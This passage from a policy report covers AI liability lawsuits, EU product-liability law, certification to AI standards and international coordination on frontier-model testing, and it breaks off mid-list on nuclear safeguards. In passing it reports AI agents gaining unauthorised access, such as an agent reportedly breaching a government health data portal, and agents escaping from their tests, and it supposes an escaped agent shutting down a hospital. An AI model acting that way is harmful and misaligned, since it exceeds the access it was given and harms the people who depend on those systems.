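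That argument is clever but not conclusive, because a model can recognise a long passage of a published novel more easily than it can tell dangerous medical advice from useful information. A rule that works for copyright may work badly for medicine. OpenAI has since discontinued the model, and nobody has proved the allegations in court.

### The American cases

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, filed the best-known private suit, *Raine v. OpenAI*, in California in August 2025. They allege defective design and failure to warn, under both strict product liability and negligence. OpenAI denies responsibility and blames misuse of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

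ThePrint reported that after the Raines sued, OpenAI announced that parents would be able to limit how teenagers use ChatGPT and receive an alert if a teenager seemed to be in distress. The suit may have changed the company's conduct long before any verdict. But the main evidence for this is the timing, and the publicity about Adam's death might have led to the same changes without a lawsuit.

Defendants in these cases can dispute whether a chatbot is a product. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT isn't a product and that chatbots aren't liable for criminal use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in November the company again asked for dismissal (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended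 FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). If the court agrees that ChatGPT isn't a product, the plaintiffs lose their product claims, but a negligence claim doesn't depend on that question.

An earlier ruling favoured plaintiffs. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, to the extent that they concerned the design of its app rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed. The parties later settled, so no appeal court reviewed the ruling.

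In April 2026 a judge rejected an attempt to stop the federal suit over the Greenwich deaths, finding that a similar case in a state court did not displace it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths*, 2026). This was a procedural ruling, and the judge did not decide whether OpenAI was responsible for the deaths.

On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts over ChatGPT's design and marketing (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). The suits were effectively a joint effort, since they share lawyers and long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states allege deceptive marketing and public nuisance, and they want damages and civil penalties. They also want courts to bar OpenAI from developing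 models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values, according to NDTV's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Claiming ChatGPT Harms Children*. No developer can currently guarantee that convincingly, so such an order might amount to a ban, and a court may well hesitate to grant it in a consumer protection case.

Lawsuits could cost developers much more than the fines in the new AI laws. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) puts Meta's recent settlement over children's safety at $18 billion, which is 15 times the maximum EU fine for the invented developer. This is a reason to take liability seriously as a deterrent, although OpenAI's cases may end very differently. As far as is publicly known, none of the suits described here had led to a verdict against OpenAI by early December 2026.

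These cases mostly concern people who talked to a chatbot, and the conversations often survive, so a jury can read what the model wrote. Plaintiffs would rarely have such good evidence after a cyberattack or a biological attack.

### The law in the European Union

The EU planned two liability laws for AI but adopted only one. The other, an AI liability directive that the Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped victims sue for negligence. If a company had breached a relevant duty, a court could in some circumstances have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so negligence claims over AI still depend mostly on national law.

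The surviving law is the new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026. It applies only to products put on the market after that date. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so European courts should largely avoid the argument now under way in Florida.

The directive also makes it easier for victims to prove their claims. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect, or a causal link, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. A breach of mandatory safety rules can support a presumption too, so a company that violates the AI Act might owe damages as well as a fine.

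But only individuals can claim under it, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to private property or data. If an AI agent hacked a company's systems, the company would have to sue under other laws. Unless a member state decides otherwise, a producer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Developers of frontier models might use that defence often, because researchers understand little about how the models work.

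### Liability compared with regulation

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) asks when a society should let people sue after an accident and when it should set safety rules beforehand. The answer depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Frontier AI developers usually know their own models better than officials do. This mostly favours liability, which lets developers choose the precautions. The advantage is smaller than in most industries because models often surprise their developers.

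It is harder to say whether lawsuits or regulation costs less. Courts spend money only when somebody sues, while regulators also have to supervise companies that never hurt anyone. But lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate people. Shavell's 2008 article cites estimates that legal and other costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar victims receive.

The other two considerations favour regulation, at least for the gravest dangers. Suppose that a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and that a $1 billion safeguard would cut the chance to 0.1%. The safeguard reduces expected harm by $9 billion, so it is worth buying. But a developer with $50 billion in assets can't lose more than that, so the safeguard reduces its own expected loss by only 0.9% of $50 billion, or $450 million, which is less than the safeguard costs. Economists call this the *judgment-proof problem*.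 A large developer could pay for an accident at SB 53's catastrophic threshold of $1 billion in damage, but no developer could pay for a pandemic.

A developer may also escape a lawsuit because nobody can trace the harm to its model. Courts could in theory make up for this by awarding more in the cases that succeed. If victims hold the developer liable for one accident in four, damages of four times the harm would restore the right incentive. But the damages required soon exceed what the developer can pay. If each accident caused $10 billion of harm and victims could trace only one in ten to the developer, each successful claim would have to yield $100 billion.

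Regulation is also imperfect, because regulators don't know exactly how much safety to require. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, concludes that neither liability nor regulation is necessarily better and that using both generally works best. Rules can require precautions that a judgment-proof company would skip, and the prospect of lawsuits gives it a reason to deal with dangers the rules missed.

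### Insurance as a partial answer

Compulsory insurance could make a developer pay for more of the harm it might cause. Suppose a law required the developer in the trillion-dollar example to insure against $200 billion of that harm. A fair premium would be $2 billion without the safeguard and $200 million with it. The $1 billion safeguard would save the developer $1.8 billion in premiums, so the developer would buy it.

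An insurer can reward a developer with a lower premium for using a safeguard only if it can see whether the safeguard is in place. If it can't, full insurance may make the developer careless. Shavell notes that insurers usually respond by covering only part of the loss.

Insurers would also need to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, from models that change every few months. Some are moving away from AI risks. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Insurers can go bankrupt too, so the largest losses would still fall on victims or governments. The United States requires nuclear power station operators to buy insurance and share the cost of a large accident, but caps what they owe. SB 53 doesn't require frontier developers to buy insurance.

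### Could liability do the job alone?

Ted Miracco, the chief executive of a security company, told Global Security Mag that "the most effective safeguard is simple product liability", because regulation will never keep pace with AI. He argued that developers would build in safety from the start if they had to pay for the misuse of their products.

The threat of damages probably deters frequent, moderate harms that victims can trace. A company that expects to lose a few lawsuits over such harms every year has a strong reason to fix the fault, and it may know how to do so better than a regulator. The threat is less effective against a catastrophe, because the damages come too late and the company can't pay them.

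In 2024, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that when a model causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts award *punitive damages*, a sum on top of compensation, to reflect the larger risk. If an accident did $10 million of damage and the court found that the same conduct had carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 trillion disaster, the developer would owe an extra $1 billion while it still existed and could pay.

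Weil's method is the most convincing reply to the judgment-proof problem, but courts would have to quantify a risk that experts can't agree about. The award would also be 100 times the compensation, and in 2003 the US Supreme Court said that punitive damages of ten times the compensation or more would rarely be constitutional. The method also works only if a small accident happens before the large one.

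Damages are even harder to recover when the model is open. The developer has no record of how a criminal used its published weights, and the victim may never learn which model the criminal used. Even if the victim finds out, the developer can blame the criminal, and the European directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

Defenders of liability can reply that a developer should foresee this kind of misuse, and that making developers pay for it would encourage them to think harder before releasing the weights, because they have no control afterwards. That might well deter a rich company if investigators could identify its model. It would do much less to deter a small laboratory with few assets, or one in a country whose courts won't enforce a foreign judgment.

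## Technical standards and certification

Auditors, regulators and courts need a description of good practice to compare with a developer's conduct, and technical standards can provide one. How much a standard helps depends on its type, because some only define terms while others set minimum requirements.

### Four kinds of standard

A *terminology standard* defines the terms that other standards use. ISO/IEC 22989, published in 2022 by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines basic AI terms. Europe's standards bodies are preparing an overview of key terms for the AI Act. StandICT.eu's *prCEN/CLC/TR 18347 Overview and architecture of standards* describes this overview as purely informative. A terminology standard sets no requirements that anyone could violate, but other standards are hard to apply without one.

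A *management system standard* describes how an organisation should run itself. The main one for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. A company that follows it must have an AI policy, give named people responsibility, assess the risks and impacts of its AI systems, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company can leave out any of them if it justifies the omission. The company also decides how much risk it will accept.

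A *test method standard* specifies how to measure something, so that two laboratories can compare results. ISO/IEC TS 4213 does this for systems that sort things into categories, such as software that labels images. It doesn't set a minimum accuracy.

A *performance threshold* sets a measurable level of performance that a system must meet. For example, the 2025 edition of the digital identity guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) allows a biometric system to mistake one person for another in at most one comparison in 10,000.

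The table applies each kind to a test of a frontier model's hacking skills.

| Kind of standard | Existing AI example | What it could settle about a hacking test |
|---|---|---|
| Terminology | ISO/IEC 22989 | What counts as a successful break-in |
| Management system | ISO/IEC 42001 | Who orders the test, who sees the result and what records they keep |
| Test method | ISO/IEC TS 4213 | Which network, tools, time limit and number of attempts to use |
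| Performance threshold | NIST's limit on false biometric matches | The highest success rate at which the developer may release the model |

Existing standards cover management systems for frontier models well, but none sets safety thresholds. Companies can therefore be certified for how they organise their safety work long before anyone has agreed on what that work should achieve.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, resembles a management system standard. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST added a supplement on generative AI in 2024. The framework is voluntary, and NIST doesn't certify anyone against it, so companies that claim to follow it usually rely on their own assessment.

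### Who writes them

The international AI standards come from a joint ISO and IEC subcommittee called SC 42, set up in 2017. Its members are national standards bodies, which nominate experts and have one vote each. A working group drafts the text, and the national bodies comment on successive versions and then vote. ISO standards typically take about three years to develop.

The committee works by consensus, which requires that no important group maintain its opposition on a matter of substance, but not that everyone agree. This gives people with conflicting interests a reason to accept the result. It can also weaken the text, because a company that dislikes a numerical limit may only need to hold out until the other members replace the number with the word "appropriate".

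The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC created a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. Experts join through their national standards bodies. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, notes that writing a standard from scratch can take a long time because so many kinds of organisation have to agree.

NIST publishes a draft, collects comments and then decides for itself without a vote. This can be quicker, but it leaves the result dependent on one government. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, also tests models. According to CSIS, it has agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release. Its staff can therefore try out methods on frontier models that most committee members see only after release.

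Standards committees generally don't pay their experts, so organisations that can spare staff have an advantage. The EU subsidises some of those that can't. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it gives an average of €1.37 million a year to ANEC, which represents consumers, and €366,000 to the European Trade Union Confederation. Those grants cover all their standards work, not just AI. If an expert costs €150,000 a year, ANEC's grant pays for about nine people to cover all consumer products. A large developer could easily afford nine people for AI standards alone.

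### How a company gets a certificate

Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 works much like certification to older management standards for quality or information security.

1. An *accreditation body*, such as UKAS in Britain or ANAB in the United States, checks that a certifier is competent and impartial. Since 2025, ISO/IEC 42006 has set extra requirements for certifiers of AI management systems.
2. The developer hires an accredited certifier, and they agree on the *scope*, meaning the offices, products and activities that the certificate will cover.
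3. The certifier's auditors read the developer's documents. These include its AI policy, its risk assessments, its internal audits, and its list of controls with reasons for any it left out.
4. The auditors interview staff and examine a sample of records to find out whether people follow the documents. If they find a serious failure, the developer must fix it before it can get a certificate.
5. The certifier issues a certificate, usually for three years. Its auditors return at least once a year for a shorter *surveillance audit*, and repeat the full audit before the certificate expires. The certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate in the meantime.

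The developer pays the certifier, and the accreditation body supervises the certifier but doesn't inspect the developer. Certification is already part of how frontier developers present themselves to customers. Anthropic, for example, announced in January 2025 that an accredited certifier had certified it to ISO/IEC 42001.

### A certified developer whose model causes harm

Suppose a developer called Cedar applies for a certificate covering "the development and provision of AI models". Cedar's rules require staff to assess the hacking risk of every model before release. Auditors pick three of Cedar's last twelve releases and find a signed assessment for each. They also interview the safety team, who know the procedure, and Cedar gets its certificate.

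In September Cedar releases a more capable model. Its staff carry out the assessment and wrongly conclude that the model gives hackers little help. Criminals use the model to shut down a hospital's computers.

In issuing the certificate, the certifier asserted that Cedar had a management system that met the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001, within the agreed scope, on the evidence the auditors saw in March. It did not assert any of the following:

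- that Cedar's models were safe, or that any outsider had tested them
- that Cedar's risk assessments reached the right conclusions
- that the level of risk Cedar had chosen to accept was reasonable
- that Cedar would follow its own procedure in September
- anything at all about the September model, which the auditors had never seen.

The certificate was accurate and Cedar followed its procedure, but the hospital still lost its computers. The certifier would have been wrong only if Cedar had lacked a working system in March, for example because staff had backdated the assessments and the auditors hadn't noticed.

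Sampling makes such mistakes fairly likely. If Cedar had skipped the assessment for one of the twelve releases, auditors picking three at random would have had a 75% chance of missing it. If Cedar had skipped two, they would have had about a 55% chance of missing both. Larger samples would reduce the risk but increase the cost of the audit, which Cedar pays for.

The standard does require Cedar to investigate the failure and correct its procedure. At the next surveillance audit, the certifier should check that Cedar has done so, and can withdraw the certificate if it hasn't. Cedar may then lose some customers who insist on certified suppliers, but withdrawal will not compensate the hospital. If the hospital sues, Cedar can present the certificate as evidence of care, and the hospital's lawyers can respond with the list above.

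A certificate still has some value. The audit can lead a developer to write down a procedure and put someone in charge of it, where before it had done neither. An organisation that must record why it released a model is also more likely to discover that it had no good reason. But a buyer who takes "ISO certified" to mean "tested and found safe" has misunderstood the certificate, and a salesperson may not correct the mistake.

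### The European route to a legal effect

A harmonised standard under the AI Act starts with a formal request from the Commission to CEN and CENELEC that names the legal requirements the standard must cover. JTC 21 writes a draft, the national bodies put it out for public comment (the *enquiry*), and a formal vote normally follows. The Commission then reviews the text against the Act. If it approves, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity begins.

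The presumption of conformity applies only to the legal requirements that the standard covers. An annex to the standard matches each clause to a legal requirement, according to the European Commission's FAQ. For example, a company that builds software for screening job applicants might follow a harmonised standard on quality management and gain the presumption for that duty. Authorities could still act at once if the software was inaccurate, because accuracy is a separate requirement.

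Cedar's certificate would bring no presumption of conformity. The Commission judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the Act's quality management duty because the standard and the Act have different purposes and mean different things by "risk". ISO's management standards generally treat risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. The Act is concerned with harm to people, which a company can cause while meeting all its objectives.

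JTC 21 therefore wrote a new standard, EN 18286, on quality management for the AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July as the first standard supporting the Act. The Commission published the reference to the standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. The original request dates from May 2023, so the first standard took nearly three and a half years to gain legal effect.

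### Why the standards are late

The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. As far as is publicly known, the only standard it had cited for the Act by early December 2026 was EN 18286, which covers quality management.

Smith, a specialist in AI standards, attributes the delay partly to the number and complexity of the standards and to the committees' limited resources. JTC 21 is one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory, and there was no international standard to copy for some of the Act's requirements. In February 2025, a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail and how they fitted together.

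In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to speed up the development of standards. A small group would finish the most delayed drafts, and a draft that passed its enquiry could skip the formal vote. In that case, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the committee would address comments from the enquiry in the next version. A standard could therefore be published with known criticisms unanswered. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members warned the changes could undermine consensus.

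Delays in writing technical standards can postpone a legal duty without anyone voting against it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites delays in preparing standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

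None of this work covers general-purpose models, because the Commission's revised request of 2025 was still limited to high-risk systems. A frontier developer could use EN 18286 if it also sold, say, its own recruitment software, but the standard wouldn't help it show that it had dealt with a model's systemic risks. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, reported that the Commission wanted to try the code of practice first, and that companies might lack legal certainty until at least 2030. Waiting makes some sense, because a committee that started in 2023 would have written rules for chatbots, and the AI Office now has to worry about agents that escape from their tests.

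### Work on frontier models in 2025 and 2026

The Frontier Model Forum has come closest to describing a shared method. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the industry body in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In 2025 it published a series of technical reports on how to put safety frameworks into practice, with separate reports on thresholds, capability assessments, safeguards and outside assessors.

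These reports are useful because they draw on people who test frontier models for a living. They are not standards in the ISO sense, because the members are the companies themselves, no consumer group or national body votes on the text, and the reports mostly describe good practice instead of setting requirements that a certifier could check. A standards committee might well use them as a first draft, which would give the developers a large influence over the final standard.

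In January 2025 NIST released a second draft of guidance on managing the risk that people misuse powerful models, and in early 2026 it released a draft on automated benchmark tests of language models. The benchmark draft is a step towards a test method standard, since it covers topics such as how to design, run and report a test. Neither draft sets a score above which a developer must not release a model.

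The European standards body ETSI has published EN 304 223, a standard on baseline cybersecurity for AI models and systems. It is relevant to protecting model weights, the area where Wang and colleagues found the least public evidence that companies had kept their 2023 promises. It isn't a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so following it doesn't create a presumption of conformity with the Act.

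The White House accord's signatories are due to have "minimum internal standards" by 31 January 2027. These may be the most influential of these texts, or the one with the least substance. Officials and six companies have about two months to do work that normally takes a committee three years.

### What shared standards would improve

Test results are easy to misread without a shared method. Suppose that two developers test models of equal skill, each of which breaks into a given network in 12% of attempts. One developer reports 12%. The other lets its model try ten times and counts the network as broken if any attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, it will report

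1 − (1 − 0.12)^10 ≈ 72%

Both figures are accurate, but a reader would think one model six times as dangerous as the other. A test method standard that fixed the number of attempts, or required developers to report it, would prevent this confusion. This seems to be the strongest case for standards in frontier AI, because such a standard requires no agreement about how much danger is acceptable.

A terminology standard would also give auditors a common language. The frameworks that CSIS compared call for broadly similar practices from developers but define key terms differently. The American bills define catastrophe by deaths and financial damage, while the EU also counts infrastructure disruption, violations of rights and environmental harm. A standard can't make legislatures use the same words, but it can let an auditor write one report and mark where the laws differ.

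A single method should also lower costs. The Digital Omnibus makes this point about companies that fall under several EU laws at once, and asks for new standards so that they don't have to repeat tests and paperwork. The saving is smaller for a young company, which must buy the documents, hire a consultant and pay the certifier however few customers it has. Large developers can spread those costs more easily, and they might not object if smaller rivals can't.

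### Whether committees can keep up

ISO normally reviews each standard within five years, while Anthropic's safety policy went through nine versions in under three years. A standard that listed particular hacking exercises would probably be out of date by the time it was published, and developers could train their models on the exercises in the meantime.

Committees can make a standard last longer by separating the requirements that change slowly from the tests that change quickly. Requirements to test before release, report the number of attempts and keep the records should remain valid for several generations of models. The tests could go in a separate document that an agency such as CAISI updates every few months. The drawback is that this document would contain most of what matters for safety without having gone through the consensus process that gives a standard its authority.

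### Who decides how safe is safe enough

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in 2025 that a few large companies dominated the EU's AI standards work. In response, the Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which more than half of the experts on the standards committee, JTC 21, were independent or came from civil society organisations, public authorities or academia. It added that an organisation for small businesses leads the working group on risk management, and that the committee needs the knowledge of people who build AI systems.

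The questionnaire doesn't settle the matter, because "independents" could include consultants with corporate clients. The campaigners want such consultants to disclose their clients. The Commission holds no official statistics, and the committee's own membership list shows only which national body appointed each expert. Headcounts are also a poor measure of influence, since an expert whose employer pays for full-time work on a draft will usually shape it more than one who reads it in their spare time.

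Industry influence matters much more in standards that involve moral judgments than in those that only define terms such as "neural network". For example, a statistician can measure how often recruitment software wrongly rejects qualified applicants, but deciding how often is too often is a moral judgment. When opening an inquiry into the complaint, the European Ombudsman noted that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights as well as technical ones.

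The Commission argues that elected bodies keep control. It reviews every draft before citing it, and the European Parliament or a member state can object afterwards. Anyone can comment during the enquiry. But the Commission accepts that it may not interfere with a standard's technical content if the standard satisfies the law and the procedure, and the law often uses words like "appropriate" where a hard choice has to be made.

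Outsiders also cannot easily see who made a choice. JTC 21's working documents are not public, and its code of conduct forbids participants to reveal what a named colleague said without consent. The Commission argues that drafts have no legal effect until it cites them, so the public has no overriding interest in seeing the minutes. The argument is legally respectable, but the committee has already made its compromises by the time a text has legal effect. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness.

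The hardest choice in a standard for frontier models is the pass mark, and a committee would find it no easier to justify than a legislature would. NIST could set a limit on false biometric matches because the effect of a false match is fairly predictable: the wrong person gets into an account. The damage from a model that can break into test networks is harder to predict, because it depends on how secure real networks are, what criminals do with the model and how well defenders use it.

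A committee could choose a limit such as 5% before it had good evidence for that number and revise it later, as engineers have often done with rough safety margins. A shared limit would stop each developer from setting its own, and would make it harder to raise the limit quietly when a valuable model exceeded it. The danger is that a developer whose model scored 4.9% could release it with a certificate, and a court or a customer might assume that the limit was based on evidence when it was a guess.

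## Sharing standards between countries

A model trained in one country can do harm in another. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* notes that Australia has said an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal there. If only one country requires careful testing, its developers bear the cost, and its people remain exposed to models from elsewhere. Governments therefore often call for "common standards", but the phrase covers arrangements that require very different things of them.

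### Five degrees of sharing

The table runs roughly from the weakest arrangement to the strongest, using a test of a model's hacking skills as the example.

| Degree | What it would mean for the test | What a country gives up or reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Similar wording | Every country's law requires such a test | Almost nothing |
| Same test method | Every country uses the same network, tools and number of attempts | The freedom to choose its own test, and some knowledge of what its testers look for |
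| Mutual recognition | Country A accepts country B's result without repeating the test | The final say on whether a foreign model has passed |
| Joint inspection | Inspectors from both countries visit developers in both | Trade secrets, security arrangements and possibly military work |
| Treaty with sanctions | An international body can find a country in breach, and other countries can penalise it | The right to be the only judge of its own conduct |

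The first two are easy to agree to because each government still decides what to do about a result. Mutual recognition is harder because a government has to trust foreign officials as well as the test they used. The United States and the EU accept each other's inspections of most medicine factories, but their officials first spent several years assessing each other's inspection agencies.

A treaty can also be weaker than its legal form suggests. Canada signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI in February 2025, and its foreign minister called it "the first international convention on AI and human rights", according to Canadian Lawyer's *Canada signs Council of Europe AI convention to address global risks*. The convention binds the states that ratify it, but each can choose how to apply it to private companies, and it provides no sanctions.

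### The institutes' joint tests

Government testing institutes have done the most practical work on a shared test method. Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not a founding member. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

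In the network's first joint exercise, a pilot in 2024, American, British and Singaporean experts led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, its ability to work in several languages, and whether it invented facts missing from a text it had been given.

The second exercise tested two open models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around the models' safeguards. The safeguards' strength varied with the language and the type of harm. Another AI model did some of the scoring, but its reliability also varied, so the institutes still needed people to check its scores.

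A third exercise, in 2025, moved on to agents. One group of institutes tested whether agents leaked sensitive information or helped with fraud, and another tested their hacking skills. Because few people had experience of testing agents, the institutes concentrated on how the way the tests were set up affected the results, not on how dangerous the models were.

These exercises address the problem of two laboratories reporting 12% and 72% for equally skilled models. But no government has to use the resulting methods, and none has agreed to accept another's result or to block a model that scores badly.

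The American and British AI safety institutes came closer to joint inspection in late 2024, when they jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. They examined the models but not the companies' records, and both companies took part voluntarily.

### The Hiroshima reports

The G7 countries share a voluntary code of conduct that lists 11 actions for developers of advanced AI. They agreed on it under the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan started in 2023. In February 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, launched a reporting framework for the code. The framework is a common questionnaire in which companies describe in their own words how they assess risks, protect their systems, handle incidents and mark AI-generated content. The OECD publishes the answers.

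About 20 organisations had reported to the OECD by April 2025, including several large American developers and many Japanese companies. They all answer the same questions, so their reports are easier to compare than their safety frameworks. But the OECD doesn't check the answers, and a company can describe a process at length without giving any test results. Japan and France reaffirmed the Hiroshima process at a summit in April 2026, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026).

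### The Paris call

On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted a meeting that produced the Paris call for AI safety and security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The declaration remained open to others. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out Sakana AI.

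Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. The call therefore lacks the governments of the two leading AI powers and at least two leading developers.

Signatories promise to set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by common technical standards. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. The promise to create a repository is the easiest to check, because outsiders will be able to see whether it exists and what is in it.

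The signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", so signatories in two countries could comply strictly with very different standards. The text contains no shared limit on risk. The signatories also "recognize the value" of better incident reporting and will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

Developers make one fairly specific promise about conduct, which is to put in place ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use, when many of the incidents of 2026 happened. But the promise covers only operations "within their control", which excludes copies of published weights. For those copies, developers only acknowledge the risk that users will remove safeguards, and the importance of addressing it while preserving the benefits of open models.

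The published versions of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) differ on verification. The Élysée and Dutch versions include "verification" among the areas that urgently need results, while the Canadian version omits it. No version names anyone to do the verifying.

Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the text but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*). Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could supervise models in different ways, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). So far, the call amounts to similar wording and a plan to develop shared test methods.

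### Talks between the United States and China

When the US and Chinese governments first held talks on AI risk, in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to US export controls, according to four participants quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the Chinese naturally see American proposals to limit a capability as "a trap". The two governments still agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

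In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents to each other. They also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews.com, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Such an exchange would not establish a common test, but it could lead to one.

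The incident channel needs rules before it can work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (17 November 2026) reported that public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would follow an alert. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. He thought a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to a website or other online resource.

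The US government can't rely on American law to learn of a break-in by an AI model, because the state laws may not require the developer to report it. The government might have nothing to pass on to other countries unless a company volunteered the information.

A working communication channel between countries would be valuable even without agreed standards. If an American AI agent escaped and shut down a Chinese hospital, a quick explanation could stop Beijing from mistaking the accident for an attack.

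Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in mid-November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports Bessent's statement on 20 November that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this, so the public has one participant's summary and no definition of a "major military operation". Two days before the summit opened, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, has said that September's modest results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

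### China's own proposals and standards

In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai, and published an action plan that gives the United Nations a central role and supports work on common standards. Many developing countries have little say in the G7 or the testing institutes' network, so they have reason to favor a body open to all of them. The organization would also give China more influence over international AI rules.

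China's domestic standards are stricter than American ones in some respects. Under a technical document of February 2024, which later became the basis of a national standard, developers must compile at least 500 questions that a chatbot should refuse to answer, and the chatbot must refuse at least 95% of them. Western committees have avoided setting numerical pass marks of this kind for frontier models. But most of the risks the document lists concern what a chatbot says, including political content that the authorities forbid, rather than whether the model can break into a network. China and the United States could therefore both require "safety testing" and use almost entirely different tests.

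### How nuclear safeguards work

In September 2026 Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. It asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. The first 22 endorsers did not include the United States, China, Britain or France, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

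Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons accept the agency's safeguards:

1. The state declares all its nuclear material and where it keeps it.
2. It records how much material enters, leaves and remains at each site.
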